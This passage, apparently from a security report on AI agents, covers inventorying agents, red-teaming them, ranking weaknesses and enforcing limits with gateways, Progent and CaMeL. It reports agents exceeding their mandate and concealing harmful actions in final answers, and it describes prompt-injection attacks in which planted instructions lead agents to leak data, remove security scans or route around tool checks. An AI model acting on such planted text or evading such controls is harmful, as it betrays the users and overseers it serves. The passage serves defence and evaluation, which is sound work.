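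MCP servers deserve attention because they are easy to add. A third of respondents to the Salt Labs survey had found an unauthorised, shadow or misconfigured one in the past 12 months. However, the survey comes from a company that sells agent security, and its figure counts typing errors by colleagues as well as servers run by attackers. Assessors can also miss servers by checking too few locations. Canale and Soulis's detector, for example, reads MCP settings in a user's profile, so it misses servers that a developer declares inside a project folder.

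Configuration checks take few resources to run and give the same result each time, so they are easy to automate. They can show that the support agent is able to email a stranger, but not whether a cleverly worded ticket would cause it to.

### Attacking a copy

To answer that question, somebody has to attack the agent. The company should use a copy with the same model, prompt, tools and permissions, fill its database with made-up customers, and direct its email to a mailbox the company controls. An attack succeeds if customer data arrives in that mailbox, whatever the agent says in its reply to the customer.

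Checking the reply alone would miss many successful attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave a final answer that concealed it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation before they wrote their attacks, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

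Human testers are slow and expensive, so several groups have automated the work. In July 2026, *GPT‑Red* introduced a model that OpenAI trained through self-play to attack other models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defending model fail, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still finished their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

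OpenAI then gave GPT-Red and human testers the same scenarios in its own replica of the competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Both figures come from OpenAI's internal test, which outsiders haven't repeated. They also can't be compared with the 0.5% to 8.5% in the original competition, which are percentages of attempts rather than scenarios. A tester who succeeds in 3% of attempts and makes 20 per scenario would succeed in about 46% of scenarios, if all were equally hard. The gap between 84% and 13% therefore depends partly on how many attempts each side made, and OpenAI doesn't give those numbers alongside the percentages.

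The live test is perhaps more convincing. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is good evidence that the model resists GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it resists other attackers, because it trained against GPT-Red. OpenAI still uses human and outside testers. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company had already used automated attackers to find and patch weaknesses in a browser agent. GPT-Red remains internal, so other companies benefit only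 through OpenAI's models and have to test their own tools and permissions by other means.

*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem from the defender's side. The system works on the assumption that some of the agent's sources already contain planted instructions, and tries to locate them. It first maps the agent's tools, sources and the sensitive actions the agent can take. It then sends ordinary-looking requests that lead the agent to each source, and examines what the agent read and did. When it finds a planted instruction, it temporarily blocks that instruction so that later requests explore elsewhere.

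On one benchmark, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent's model and the strongest attack, PI-Hunter located 83% of the compromised sources, compared with 26% for a testing agent without this structure. The gap was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 48% against 35%. When a filter called PIGuard protected the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, both figures fell, to 30% and 15%, partly because the filter stopped some of the planted text. The initial mapping helped considerably, as requests written for particular sources found 48% of the compromised ones, while generic requests found 19%.

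The researchers could calculate these percentages because they knew where the benchmark's instructions were. A company that runs PI-Hunter and finds three planted instructions doesn't know how many there were in total. He and colleagues also haven't shown how well the system works in live environments. A run that finds nothing is some reassurance, but at a 48% detection rate it would be a mistake to treat the sources as safe.

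*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what to keep after an attack succeeds. Most automated methods save the attack itself. If it fails on the next version of the agent, testers can't tell whether the weakness is gone or the old wording no longer works. Mao, Qian and colleagues instead had an AI researcher write an explanation before each attack, including the condition that makes the weakness possible and the evidence that would refute the explanation. The system kept an explanation only after confirming it repeatedly.

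One of these explanations concerns harm split across steps. A coding agent made six routine edits to a settings file, which together removed the security scan from the company's software build. Checking each edit separately would have missed this. Another describes agents that accept a claim of ownership in place of proof of authorisation.

The system collected 117 explanations in tests of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each with three models. Attacks built from these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time with a single attempt at each new case, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method. Some of that lead came from using a stronger model to plan the attacks. When Mao and colleagues gave their system the rivals' model and retested it against one target, it tied on one benchmark, led by one percentage point on another, and led by about 11 points on the third. The saved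 explanations still seem useful because they identify weaknesses that an engineer can repair and a later tester can check.

### How often to reassess

A company can scan on a schedule or reassess an agent whenever its model, tools, prompt or permissions change. With weekly scans, a change made at a random time goes unscanned for three and a half days on average, and for up to seven. A check triggered by the change could run within minutes and show, for instance, the email tool's new recipient argument.

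However, triggers work only for changes that produce a signal. A model provider may update a model without changing its name, an employee can start a new script on a laptop without telling anyone, and attackers invent techniques without touching the company's systems. Scheduled scans are still necessary for these changes.

Running every test after every change also takes a lot of staff time. If the company has 70 agents that each change twice a month, and a full attack test takes someone three hours, the tests take 420 hours a month, or between two and three full-time jobs. To save time, the company could run the automated configuration check after every change and keep the full attack test for a new model or for changes that give the agent more authority. For a small edit to the prompt, rerunning a handful of earlier attacks may be enough, unless the edit removes a safety instruction.

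A company that switches to a new model should search for new weaknesses as well as rerun its old tests. Mao and colleagues took explanations discovered on one model and used them against another. On average, these succeeded 88% as often as explanations discovered on the target itself, but some pairs of models did worse. Explanations from MiniMax M2.7 succeeded 43% of the time against Kimi K2.6, while Kimi's own succeeded 71% of the time. A company that switched from MiniMax to Kimi and reran only its saved attacks would think Kimi safer than it is.

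### How discovery fails

The clearest sign of failure is a running agent that isn't in the inventory. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a scheduled job that compares the activity records AI systems produce with the inventory. When a record comes from an unregistered system, the job opens a new entry, marks it as pending and asks an administrator to assign an owner. It also logs each run that finds nothing. The job can't detect a system that produces no activity records, but it does catch an agent that a team connected to the company's monitoring and forgot to register.

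An empty result can also mean that the scan is broken. Canale and Soulis's detector therefore sends a summary after every scan, so a missing summary from a laptop indicates a fault. Each report lists what the scan could not read.

Stale records are harder to notice because the inventory looks complete. The support agent's entry may have the right name but list tools from before the update and an owner who left in the spring. Recording when somebody last confirmed each fact makes such entries easier to find, as does checking for owners whose accounts no longer work.

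Some findings are hard to reproduce because an agent can respond differently to the same text. For example, an assessor reports that the support agent leaked data, the tool's maintainers try the same ticket twice, nothing happens, and they close the report. If an attack works 5% of the time, two attempts will both fail in about 90% of cases, and the maintainers would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

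For this reason, a finding should record the number of attempts and successes, the versions of the model, prompt and tools, the agent's permissions at the time, and a log of its actions. It should also give the suspected cause, which here is that the email tool accepts any recipient. The maintainers can check that directly, even when the model refuses every test ticket. Whoever ranks the finding will then know that the agent is still able to leak the data.

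## Ranking findings and assigning them

A thorough search usually finds more weaknesses than a company can repair in a month, so somebody has to decide which to repair first. That person needs a list of weaknesses, but monitoring tools mostly produce alerts.

### Detections, incidents and standing weaknesses

Salomon and colleagues separate several things that security teams often keep in one queue. A detection is a signal at one moment that somebody has to check. An incident is a bounded event, such as an unauthorised action or actual harm, that somebody has to contain. A standing weakness lasts until somebody changes the system.

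At the fictional company, a log entry about an email to an unfamiliar domain is a detection. If the email contained the customer list, the company has an incident. The standing weakness is that the email tool accepts any recipient, whether or not anyone has ever sent such an email.

The two coding agents that deleted scratch tables show why the separation matters. Each had issued DROP TABLE, a database command that removes a table and everything in it. The commands may well have set off alerts, but reviewers found both actions authorised and harmless, so neither was an incident. A team that only works through alerts would close both alerts and leave the agents with the same access.

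Salomon and colleagues call the weakness behind both commands an agentic posture vulnerability. The posture is the standing combination of an agent's settings, permissions and controls, and it counts as a vulnerability when four conditions hold:

1. The combination persists beyond a single event or run.
2. It applies to at least one kind of task that the organisation has approved or routinely expects.
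3. The agent can cause a consequential effect.
4. That effect exceeds the agent's mandate, or lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for anyone to govern the agent's authority.

An agent's mandate is what it has authority to do for a task, according to its instructions, tickets, company policy and approved exceptions. These sources can support an action, contradict it or leave the matter unknown. A person reviews unknown cases, which don't automatically count as violations.

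The email weakness meets all four conditions. It persists until someone changes the tool or the agent's access to it, it applies to ordinary tickets, and it lets the agent send customer data to a stranger, which goes beyond answering the customer on the ticket. Switching off approvals on an agent that can only read public web pages wouldn't qualify, because the agent can't do anything consequential. Many cases will be less clear, and Salomon and colleagues concede that the boundary is partly a matter of judgement.

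The definition is still a proposal from a security company's staff, who give one case in support and no evidence of how common such cases are. They list tests that could count against the definition but haven't run them. One is whether teams that keep these records close more weaknesses than teams that handle only alerts.

### What to record

The proposal includes a minimum record with eight fields. Here it is with entries for the support agent:

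| Field | What it holds | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and class | A stable identifier, a title and the type of gap | Agent can email anyone; tool too broad for the task |
| Exposure window and scope | First and latest sightings; agents and systems affected | First seen in Monday's test; other users of the tool not yet checked |
| Mandate basis | The tasks and policies that define authorised effects | Answer the customer on the ticket |
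| Effective authority and gap | What the agent can cause, and the missing limit | Can send any customer's data anywhere; no check on recipients |
| Evidence | Settings, logs, tests and linked alerts | Tool definition; test email that reached an outside mailbox |
| Owner and disposition | Owners, status, priority, target date, other controls in place | Email tool's maintainers; open |
| Remediation | The change in authority or control | Restrict the recipient to the customer on the ticket |
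| Closure evidence | Proof of the change across everything affected | Re-test of every agent that calls the tool |

The remediation field requires more than a new alert rule. In the DROP TABLE case, the suggested repair is to make production access read-only by default, grant wider access only when a task needs it, and require separate authorisation before any change to a production database's structure.

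### What the published scores measure

Most scoring systems for software weaknesses start from a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public identifier for one known flaw. Flaws in agent products can have CVEs. Salomon and colleagues mention a flaw in how Claude Code asked for confirmation, which had a CVE, a list of affected versions and a patch. The email weakness has no CVE because every part works as documented and there is no corrected version to install.

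The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". Its Base metrics describe the flaw itself, and other metrics adjust for known attacks and the organisation's own circumstances. NVD supplies only the Base metrics. CVSS uses worst-case values for the others until somebody fills them in, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification. A flawed library in an isolated test agent therefore starts with the same score as it would on a public server. This default is reasonable because NVD's staff can't know every reader's network, but it leaves the company to account for the isolation.

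CVSS works poorly when the danger comes from a combination of parts. An assessor would struggle to score the email weakness by hand, because the tool is supposed to send email and the credential is supposed to read customer records. Neither looks like a flaw alone. *SkillVetBench* (2026) reports a related problem with agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads. Its data-exposure and supply-chain entries had CVSS scores of 1.84 and 2.30, both in the Low band, but its LLM judge rated both suspicious because of what their instructions could lead an agent to do. The judge may be wrong, but the disagreement is a reason to review such skills.

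The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) looks closer to a useful basis for ranking findings. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes an EPSS score as the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. But this includes failed attempts and attempts against other organisations. EPSS also only covers CVEs, so it has no score for the email weakness.

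The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must have a CVE, reliable evidence of real attacks, and a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update, to be listed. A failed attack on a decoy machine counts as evidence, but scanning and published demonstrations don't. A listing is therefore a strong reason to fix a flaw quickly. The email weakness could never be listed, however often attackers used it, so its absence from the catalogue isn't reassuring.

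A June 2026 directive tells federal agencies to rank their patching by four criteria: how exposed the system is, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how great the technical impact would be (CISA, 2026). The company can apply all but the catalogue criterion to its support agent. The agent is exposed because anyone can send it a ticket, and an attack could be automated because a script could send hundreds.

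Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) probably fits best, because it is a decision tree and doesn't require a severity score. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes the agency's own tree. An analyst considers known exploitation, technical impact, automation, how widely essential services depend on the product, and the effect on public well-being. The answers lead to one of four decisions:

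- Track: repair on the normal schedule.
- Track*: the same schedule, with closer monitoring.
- Attend: involve supervisors and repair sooner than normal.
- Act: involve leadership and repair as soon as possible.

CISA designed this decision tree for its own work and refers other organisations to alternatives. Even with a suitable tree, someone has to work out what the agent's permissions allow in combination before they can answer the question about impact. The five inputs also don't include the cost of repair.

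### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing a score for agents called the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 is dated 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, adds ten factors that can make a weakness more dangerous in an agent, and applies multipliers for the state of the threat and for existing mitigations.

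*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, shows how the earlier version 0.5 worked. AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the part that comes from the agent factors:

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) / 2 × threat multiplier × mitigation factor

The analysis used a mitigation factor of 1. It set the threat multiplier to 0.97 because its attacks had been demonstrated but not observed in production. With those values, a weakness with a CVSS score of 3.0 and an AARS of 8.0 gets 5.3, which moves it from Low to Medium. But the average can also lower a score. One of the payment threats, in which an attacker plants misleading material before the user signs, has a CVSS score of 8.3. An AARS of 6.0 would lower it to 6.9, just below the High band, even though the agent factors are meant to represent added danger.

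Version 0.8 revised the model, so these sums may not apply to it, but it still needs a CVSS baseline, the hardest number to produce for a combination of permissions. OWASP also includes a caveat about ordinal scales. Ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high" put things in order, but the step from low to medium needn't equal the step from medium to high, so their average isn't a quantity like dollars or hours. AIVSS is useful as a checklist of what makes an agent riskier, but a company shouldn't read much into a difference of a few tenths between scores.

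OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications ranks kinds of risk across the industry. The 2026 edition places excessive agency third, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). That ranking is a good reason to look for agents with too much power, but it doesn't help a company decide which of two such agents to fix first. Prompt injection stayed first despite few recorded incidents, and OWASP attributes the low number to teams' efforts to block it. A company with no incidents of its own should likewise be careful about concluding that one is unlikely.

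The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a rating for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the rating is based on how much a technique helps an attacker carry out cyberattacks, how broadly it works, and how easy it is to find and use. The rating covers the technique but not the system it is used on, so it would leave out most of what matters about the support agent's email tool.

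### A worked ranking

Salomon and colleagues suggest considering impact, reachable systems, autonomy and several other factors, but they don't claim to have a validated score either. A company that wants to compare different kinds of findings can instead estimate the probability of harm in a month and multiply it by the loss to get the expected monthly loss, called risk here.

Suppose the fictional company has three findings. The first is the email weakness. The second is a flawed software library in a test agent, which runs in a sandbox with no route to the internet. An attacker who somehow got through it could do great damage, but that is unlikely. The third is that a chatbot is sometimes rude to customers. All the figures are invented, with losses in thousands of dollars:

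| Job | Monthly probability | Loss | Risk removed per month | Hours | Risk removed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the email weakness | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Update the library | 0.02 | 200 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct the rude output | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 10 | 0.18 |
| Add an interim gateway rule for email | – | – | 27 | 1 | 27 |

The email weakness ranks first by risk, followed by the library and then the rudeness. The library moves ahead of the email weakness if we rank by risk removed per hour, because its update is quick. The interim rule ranks above all three repairs, since it takes an hour and removes 90% of the largest risk. The other 10% remains because the rule allows any address in the customer database, including those of customers not on the ticket.

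The order of the repairs affects how much the company can expect to lose while it waits for them. If one engineer works 160 hours a month and does the repairs in order of risk, the expected loss before the last repair is about $9,100. Starting with the library reduces it to about $8,500. If the engineer adds the gateway rule first, then updates the library, corrects the rudeness and finally repairs the email tool, the expected loss falls to about $1,400. The rule takes an hour to add and saves over $7,000, compared with $600 from reordering the repairs. So a company should check whether a quick restriction could remove most of any risk on the list before deciding the order of repairs.

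### Where the numbers come from

The probabilities are the weakest part of this calculation. An attack test might show that a planted instruction works 5% of the time. With seven independent attempts a month, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. With twenty attempts, it is about 64%. The test can measure the 5% success rate, but the number of attempts has to come from logs, other companies' experience or a guess.

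The ranking can stay the same despite large errors in the estimates. The email weakness would still have the largest risk if its probability were 0.05, since 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the library's risk is 4. The interim rule would still come first by risk removed per hour if it removed only 10% of the email risk, because 3 per hour is more than the library's 2. If a plausible change in the estimates would reverse the order of two jobs, either they are close enough that the choice hardly matters or somebody should spend an hour getting a better estimate.

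Loss estimates should reflect what the agent did in a test as well as whether the attack succeeded. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading each run by the worst action the agent took. The scale runs from level 0, where the agent only does what the user asked or refuses the planted instruction, to level 6, where it might, for example, send data to an outside address and then delete the record of sending it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, one defence had an attack success rate of zero, but the agent still took an action outside its permitted scope. A company that looked only at the success rate might have dropped that finding from its list. AI judges mostly agreed with grades that a program computed from the logs, but they all had trouble recognising chains of escalating actions, so the program is still needed to grade the worst cases.

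Ranking by expected loss also gives a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster the same priority when probability times loss is equal. The rude chatbot, at 0.9 × 2, has the same expected loss as a 0.9% chance of losing $200,000. A small company that couldn't survive losing $200,000 has good reason to deal with that risk first.

### Who does the work

A weakness created by a combination of permissions tends to have several possible owners. The email tool's maintainers can fairly say it does what other departments asked for. The database team issued a credential that works, and the gateway team's rule permits exactly the tool it names. If each team checks only its own part, nobody fixes the combination. In their record of the DROP TABLE case, Salomon and colleagues call for named owners for the platform, the identities and the database controls.

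With that many people involved, one person should answer for the whole finding and give the others specific tasks. For the support agent, that person could be the lead maintainer of the email tool, because the permanent repair is a change to the tool. The gateway team would be assigned the one-hour rule. If the company decides to accept some of the risk, a manager with the authority to accept a $100,000 loss should sign for it and set a date to review the decision. An engineer who closes a ticket as "accepted" usually doesn't have that authority.

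Assignment also changes the ranking. The single engineer in the example had to do the jobs one at a time. But if the test agent's developers update the library while the maintainers work on the email tool, it doesn't matter which job ranks higher. Ranking matters only among jobs that need the same people, so each team needs its own ordered list as well as the company's overall one.

### Errors in ranking

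A team that ranks by severity alone would put the library first, because its possible loss is the largest and it probably has a high CVSS score. The email weakness has no score, so it might not appear at all. Ranking by probability alone is no better, because it puts the rude chatbot first.

Counting one weakness several times also distorts the list. Suppose one tool reports the email tool's open recipient field, another reports the broad database credential, and a third raises ten alerts about unusual emails. If the company opens twelve findings and gives each a risk of 30, its expected loss appears to be $360,000 a month when it is actually $30,000. The longer queue leaves less time to judge each entry. The alerts belong in the evidence field of one record, as the two DROP TABLE commands do.

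The other two reports are harder to merge because their fixes overlap. Narrowing the credential might remove 25 of the same 30, and restricting the recipient removes all 30, so the two figures can't be added together. The company could link the two jobs and, after finishing the first, recalculate how much the second would remove. It may still want to narrow the credential after restricting the recipient, because the restriction doesn't stop the dishonest customer.

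The most tempting error is to close the email finding once the interim rule is running. The rule cuts the risk from 30 to 3, so the 40-hour repair removes only 0.075 per hour and ranks below the rude chatbot. But the 3 is correct only while the rule works. If there is a 10% chance in any month that somebody edits the rule or connects the agent by another route, the risk is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7, nearly twice as much. The record should therefore keep both figures, 30 without the rule and 3 with it, and a target date for the repair. Without a date, new two-hour jobs could keep pushing the repair down the list indefinitely.

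Salomon and colleagues allow a reliable gate to close a finding, provided somebody re-tests it across everything affected. That could apply to a permanent recipient check that has an owner and covers every agent using the email tool. It doesn't apply to a temporary rule for one agent, and still less to a rule written for another purpose that happens to block the test email.

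## Enforcing limits on live requests and actions

The interim gateway rule for the support agent's email came first in the ranking because an hour's work removed 90% of the largest risk. That estimate assumes that every email passes through the gateway, that the agent can't change the rule, and that the rule does what its author meant. James Anderson set out much the same three conditions in 1972 for a reference monitor, the part of a computer system that checks each attempt to reach a protected resource. The system must always invoke the monitor, which must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

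### Anderson's criteria and the gateway

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the criteria to AI agents and concludes that rules written in a prompt satisfy none of them. A model can ignore such a rule, text that the agent reads later can contradict it, and nobody can predict how the model will weigh the two.

Checks in code can also fail. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three coding agents that run on a developer's own computer. The access checks were in individual tools, so when the file tool blocked a write to a file, the agent could still write to it through the command shell. Even a flawless check in the file tool wouldn't have prevented this, because the system didn't run that check on shell commands.

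For the support agent's gateway, the criteria come out as follows.

- **Always invoked.** The agent must have no password for the mail server or the database and no network route to either. If a settings file on the agent's machine contains the mail server's password, the gateway is optional.
- **Tamper-proof.** The agent, and anyone who can feed it text, must be unable to change the rules, the tool definitions they refer to, or the gateway's software. The malicious LiteLLM versions broke this condition before customers had even installed them.
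- **Small enough to verify.** A whole gateway probably fails here, because it also authenticates callers, translates protocols and keeps logs. The part that makes the decision can still be small, perhaps twenty rules that an engineer can read in an afternoon. A guardrail classifier can't pass however carefully someone installs it, since nobody can tell from its weights which emails it will let through.

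### Listing the routes and choosing the controls

Complete mediation starts with a list of effects. Somebody goes through everything the agent could change or send, and asks by which routes it could do so. Each route then needs a decision: close it, or put a control on it. Here is part of the list for the support agent:

| Route | Possible harm | Decision | Control | If the control breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
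| Email tool | Customer data reaches a stranger | Mediate | Gateway rule on the recipient | Hold the email |
| Database lookup | Agent collects many customers' records | Mediate | Access only to the customer on the ticket | Refuse the lookup |
| Notes on a ticket | Refund agent acts on a planted note | Mediate | A person approves refunds above a limit | Hold the refund |
| Direct network connections | Data leaves without passing the gateway | Close | Network settings that block them | No connection |
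| Calls to the model's provider | Provider receives customer data | Mediate | Filter that removes card numbers | Hold the call |
| Wording of an answer | Customer gets a rude reply | Mediate | Tone classifier | Send the reply and log the fault |

If no legitimate task needs a route, closing it is better than mediating it, because a closed route has no rules to keep up to date. The list of routes should include functions inside the agent's own software. Progent, a system described below, can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, but Shi, He and colleagues (2025) warn that the proxy can't protect built-in tools that don't use those connections. Progent can instead be added to the agent itself with a few lines of code, which covers both kinds of tool. Auditors can later compare the gateway's log with the mail server's to find any route the list left out.

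The last column of the table shows whether each control should fail open or fail closed. A control that fails open lets requests through when it breaks, and one that fails closed refuses them. The tone classifier can fail open because a rude reply does little damage. The recipient rule should fail closed. If the gateway is down for ten minutes a day and the agent sends 2,000 emails a day, about 14 emails have to wait until the gateway returns.

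Attackers can also cause failures. Suppose the classifier that looks for other customers' data times out after two seconds and lets the email through. An attacker could plant an instruction to write an email so long that the check times out. If a control fails open, the company therefore has to consider what happens when an attacker chooses the moment of failure.

Failing closed means blocking requests when the control itself fails, whereas default deny means that a working control blocks any request its rules don't cover. A gateway can refuse every unknown tool and still allow every request when it can't reach its rule database, so the company should test both cases.

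The last step before a new rule starts blocking is for the gateway to run it in log-only mode while somebody reviews what it would have stopped. If it would have stopped none of 10,000 legitimate emails, or five days of traffic, the true rate of wrong blocks is probably below 3 in 10,000, which is less than one a day. That estimate may not hold for month-end invoices, since five days of traffic may not include them. Log-only mode also leaves the weakness open, so a rule with high stakes and few legitimate exceptions, such as the one on recipients, should start blocking at once.

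### AgentDojo and the undefended starting point

Most of the studies below use the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and a set of attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 attack cases. The attacker's instruction sits in material that the agent reads during the task.

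A program inspects the result, for instance the list of bank transfers, so an injection can't fool the grader. It measures three things:

- benign utility: the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks
- utility under attack: the share of attack cases in which it still solves the user's task, without side effects
- attack success rate: the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal comes about

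Later versions have 14 attacker goals in the workspace setting, up from six in the first version. This adds 40 × 8 = 320 cases, which is why newer papers report 949.

How much a defence can achieve on this benchmark depends heavily on the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran fixed attacks on undefended agents and found success rates of 58.6% for GPT-4o-mini, 6.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks that the project generated itself raised the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.8%. If an agent starts at 0.3%, a defence that stops nine in ten attacks can improve its result on this test only slightly, although it may help more against better attackers.

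*Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, after the first legitimate call, as if the attacker completely controlled the model. This is possible in 609 of the 949 cases. In the rest, the attacker's goal involves no such call. This is a better test of a reference monitor, which should work whether or not the attack fools the model.

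### Rules on tool names and arguments

A deterministic rule compares a tool call with written conditions and always gives the same result for the same call. Li and colleagues name AgentSpec as one system that enforces such rules outside the model. Shi and colleagues describe another, Progent, in which each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids calls that meet them. Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent an error message with the reason, so the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

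One rule might let the support agent use the email tool only when the recipient matches the address on file for the ticket. The rule should also reject calls with arguments it doesn't mention, so that parameters added to the tool later aren't allowed by default.

Writing rules for every possible task is a lot of work, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes. Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that a rule set P allows. Progent accepts a new rule set P′ automatically only if

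A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once, checks this by looking for a call that only P′ allows. If there is one, the change needs approval.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rule set allows only a search for that email. Alice's list includes a Slack summary, so the model proposes to allow reading emails and posting to Slack. This is an expansion, so it needs approval. Narrowing the Slack recipient to the user's own account then needs no approval. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If this instruction leads the model to propose a rule allowing the forwarding, the solver reports another expansion, and the approver can refuse.

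With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial rules without updates reduced it to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues report that the agents stayed about as useful as before. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that only steered the agent to another legitimate hotel, and corrected the scores for one Slack attack by hand because the benchmark counted blocked calls as successes.

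These results come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked none of them, and the 1.0% reflects how well a language model writes rules. With a careful reviewer the rate fell to zero, and only 6% of the updates needed review. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The solver flags each loosening, but someone still has to reject it. The paper also notes that hand-written rules are prone to errors, and that rules on tool calls don't protect the text of an answer.

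Strict rules also block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) put a gateway with a strict list of permitted payees in front of two recent models, using AgentDojo's bank. Without the gateway, the attack failed in all 20 cases for each model. With it, the share of clean tasks solved fell from 100% to 80%, because the gateway blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. The gateway also blocked seven tool calls that would have helped the attacker, but on this test the company would have lost more than it gained.

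### Separating the plan from untrusted text

CaMeL, a 2025 design, is meant to keep planted text away from the decision about what to do next. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains its three parts. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check policies before each call.

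Suppose someone asks the support agent to answer ticket 512. The planner's program fetches the ticket, has the quarantined model summarise the question, looks up that customer's account, drafts a reply and sends it to the address on file. An instruction in the ticket to collect a hundred customers' details may lead the quarantined model to write a strange summary, but the program has no step that looks up other customers, and the summary can't add one.

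Untrusted text can still change the values that pass through the program, such as the wording of the reply, which is why CaMeL also has policies on data. It can also influence which of the planner's prepared branches the program takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that such branches can leak private data even when every value is labelled. For example, a program might send one standard email if a customer's balance is above $10,000 and another if it is below. Neither email contains private data, but anyone who receives one learns something about the balance.

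*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies a kind of task that this pattern can't handle, in which the untrusted text itself specifies the steps. Alice's email is an example, because the planner can't write a program for the list without reading it, and reading it would break the separation.

The protection can also fail when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own instance of CaMeL, and asked the coordinator to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents followed their programs, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treats requests as trusted, so it added a step that emailed the data out.

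Their repair sends data between agents through a separate channel that planners can't read. Averaged over five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a CaMeL instance in each agent, and 0.0% with the new channel. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for nearly all of the 12.9%, while GPT-5.5 had a 0% attack success rate even without CaMeL.

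CaMeL's main drawback is that it fails many benign tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, but later reruns with policies on don't support that. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of the 97 benign tasks. Progent solved 59 and let at least 20 attacks through. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL with four newer models on the 21 benign Slack tasks. It solved 4 to 6 with policies on and 13 to 17 with them off. The paper's own system had a similar gap, solving 8 to 10 with policies on and 14 to 18 with them off, so strict policies seem to cause much of the loss, whichever system enforces them.

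Even without policies, CaMeL solved 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average than undefended agents when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planner had to finalize its program before seeing the data, and the data then required a step that the program didn't include.

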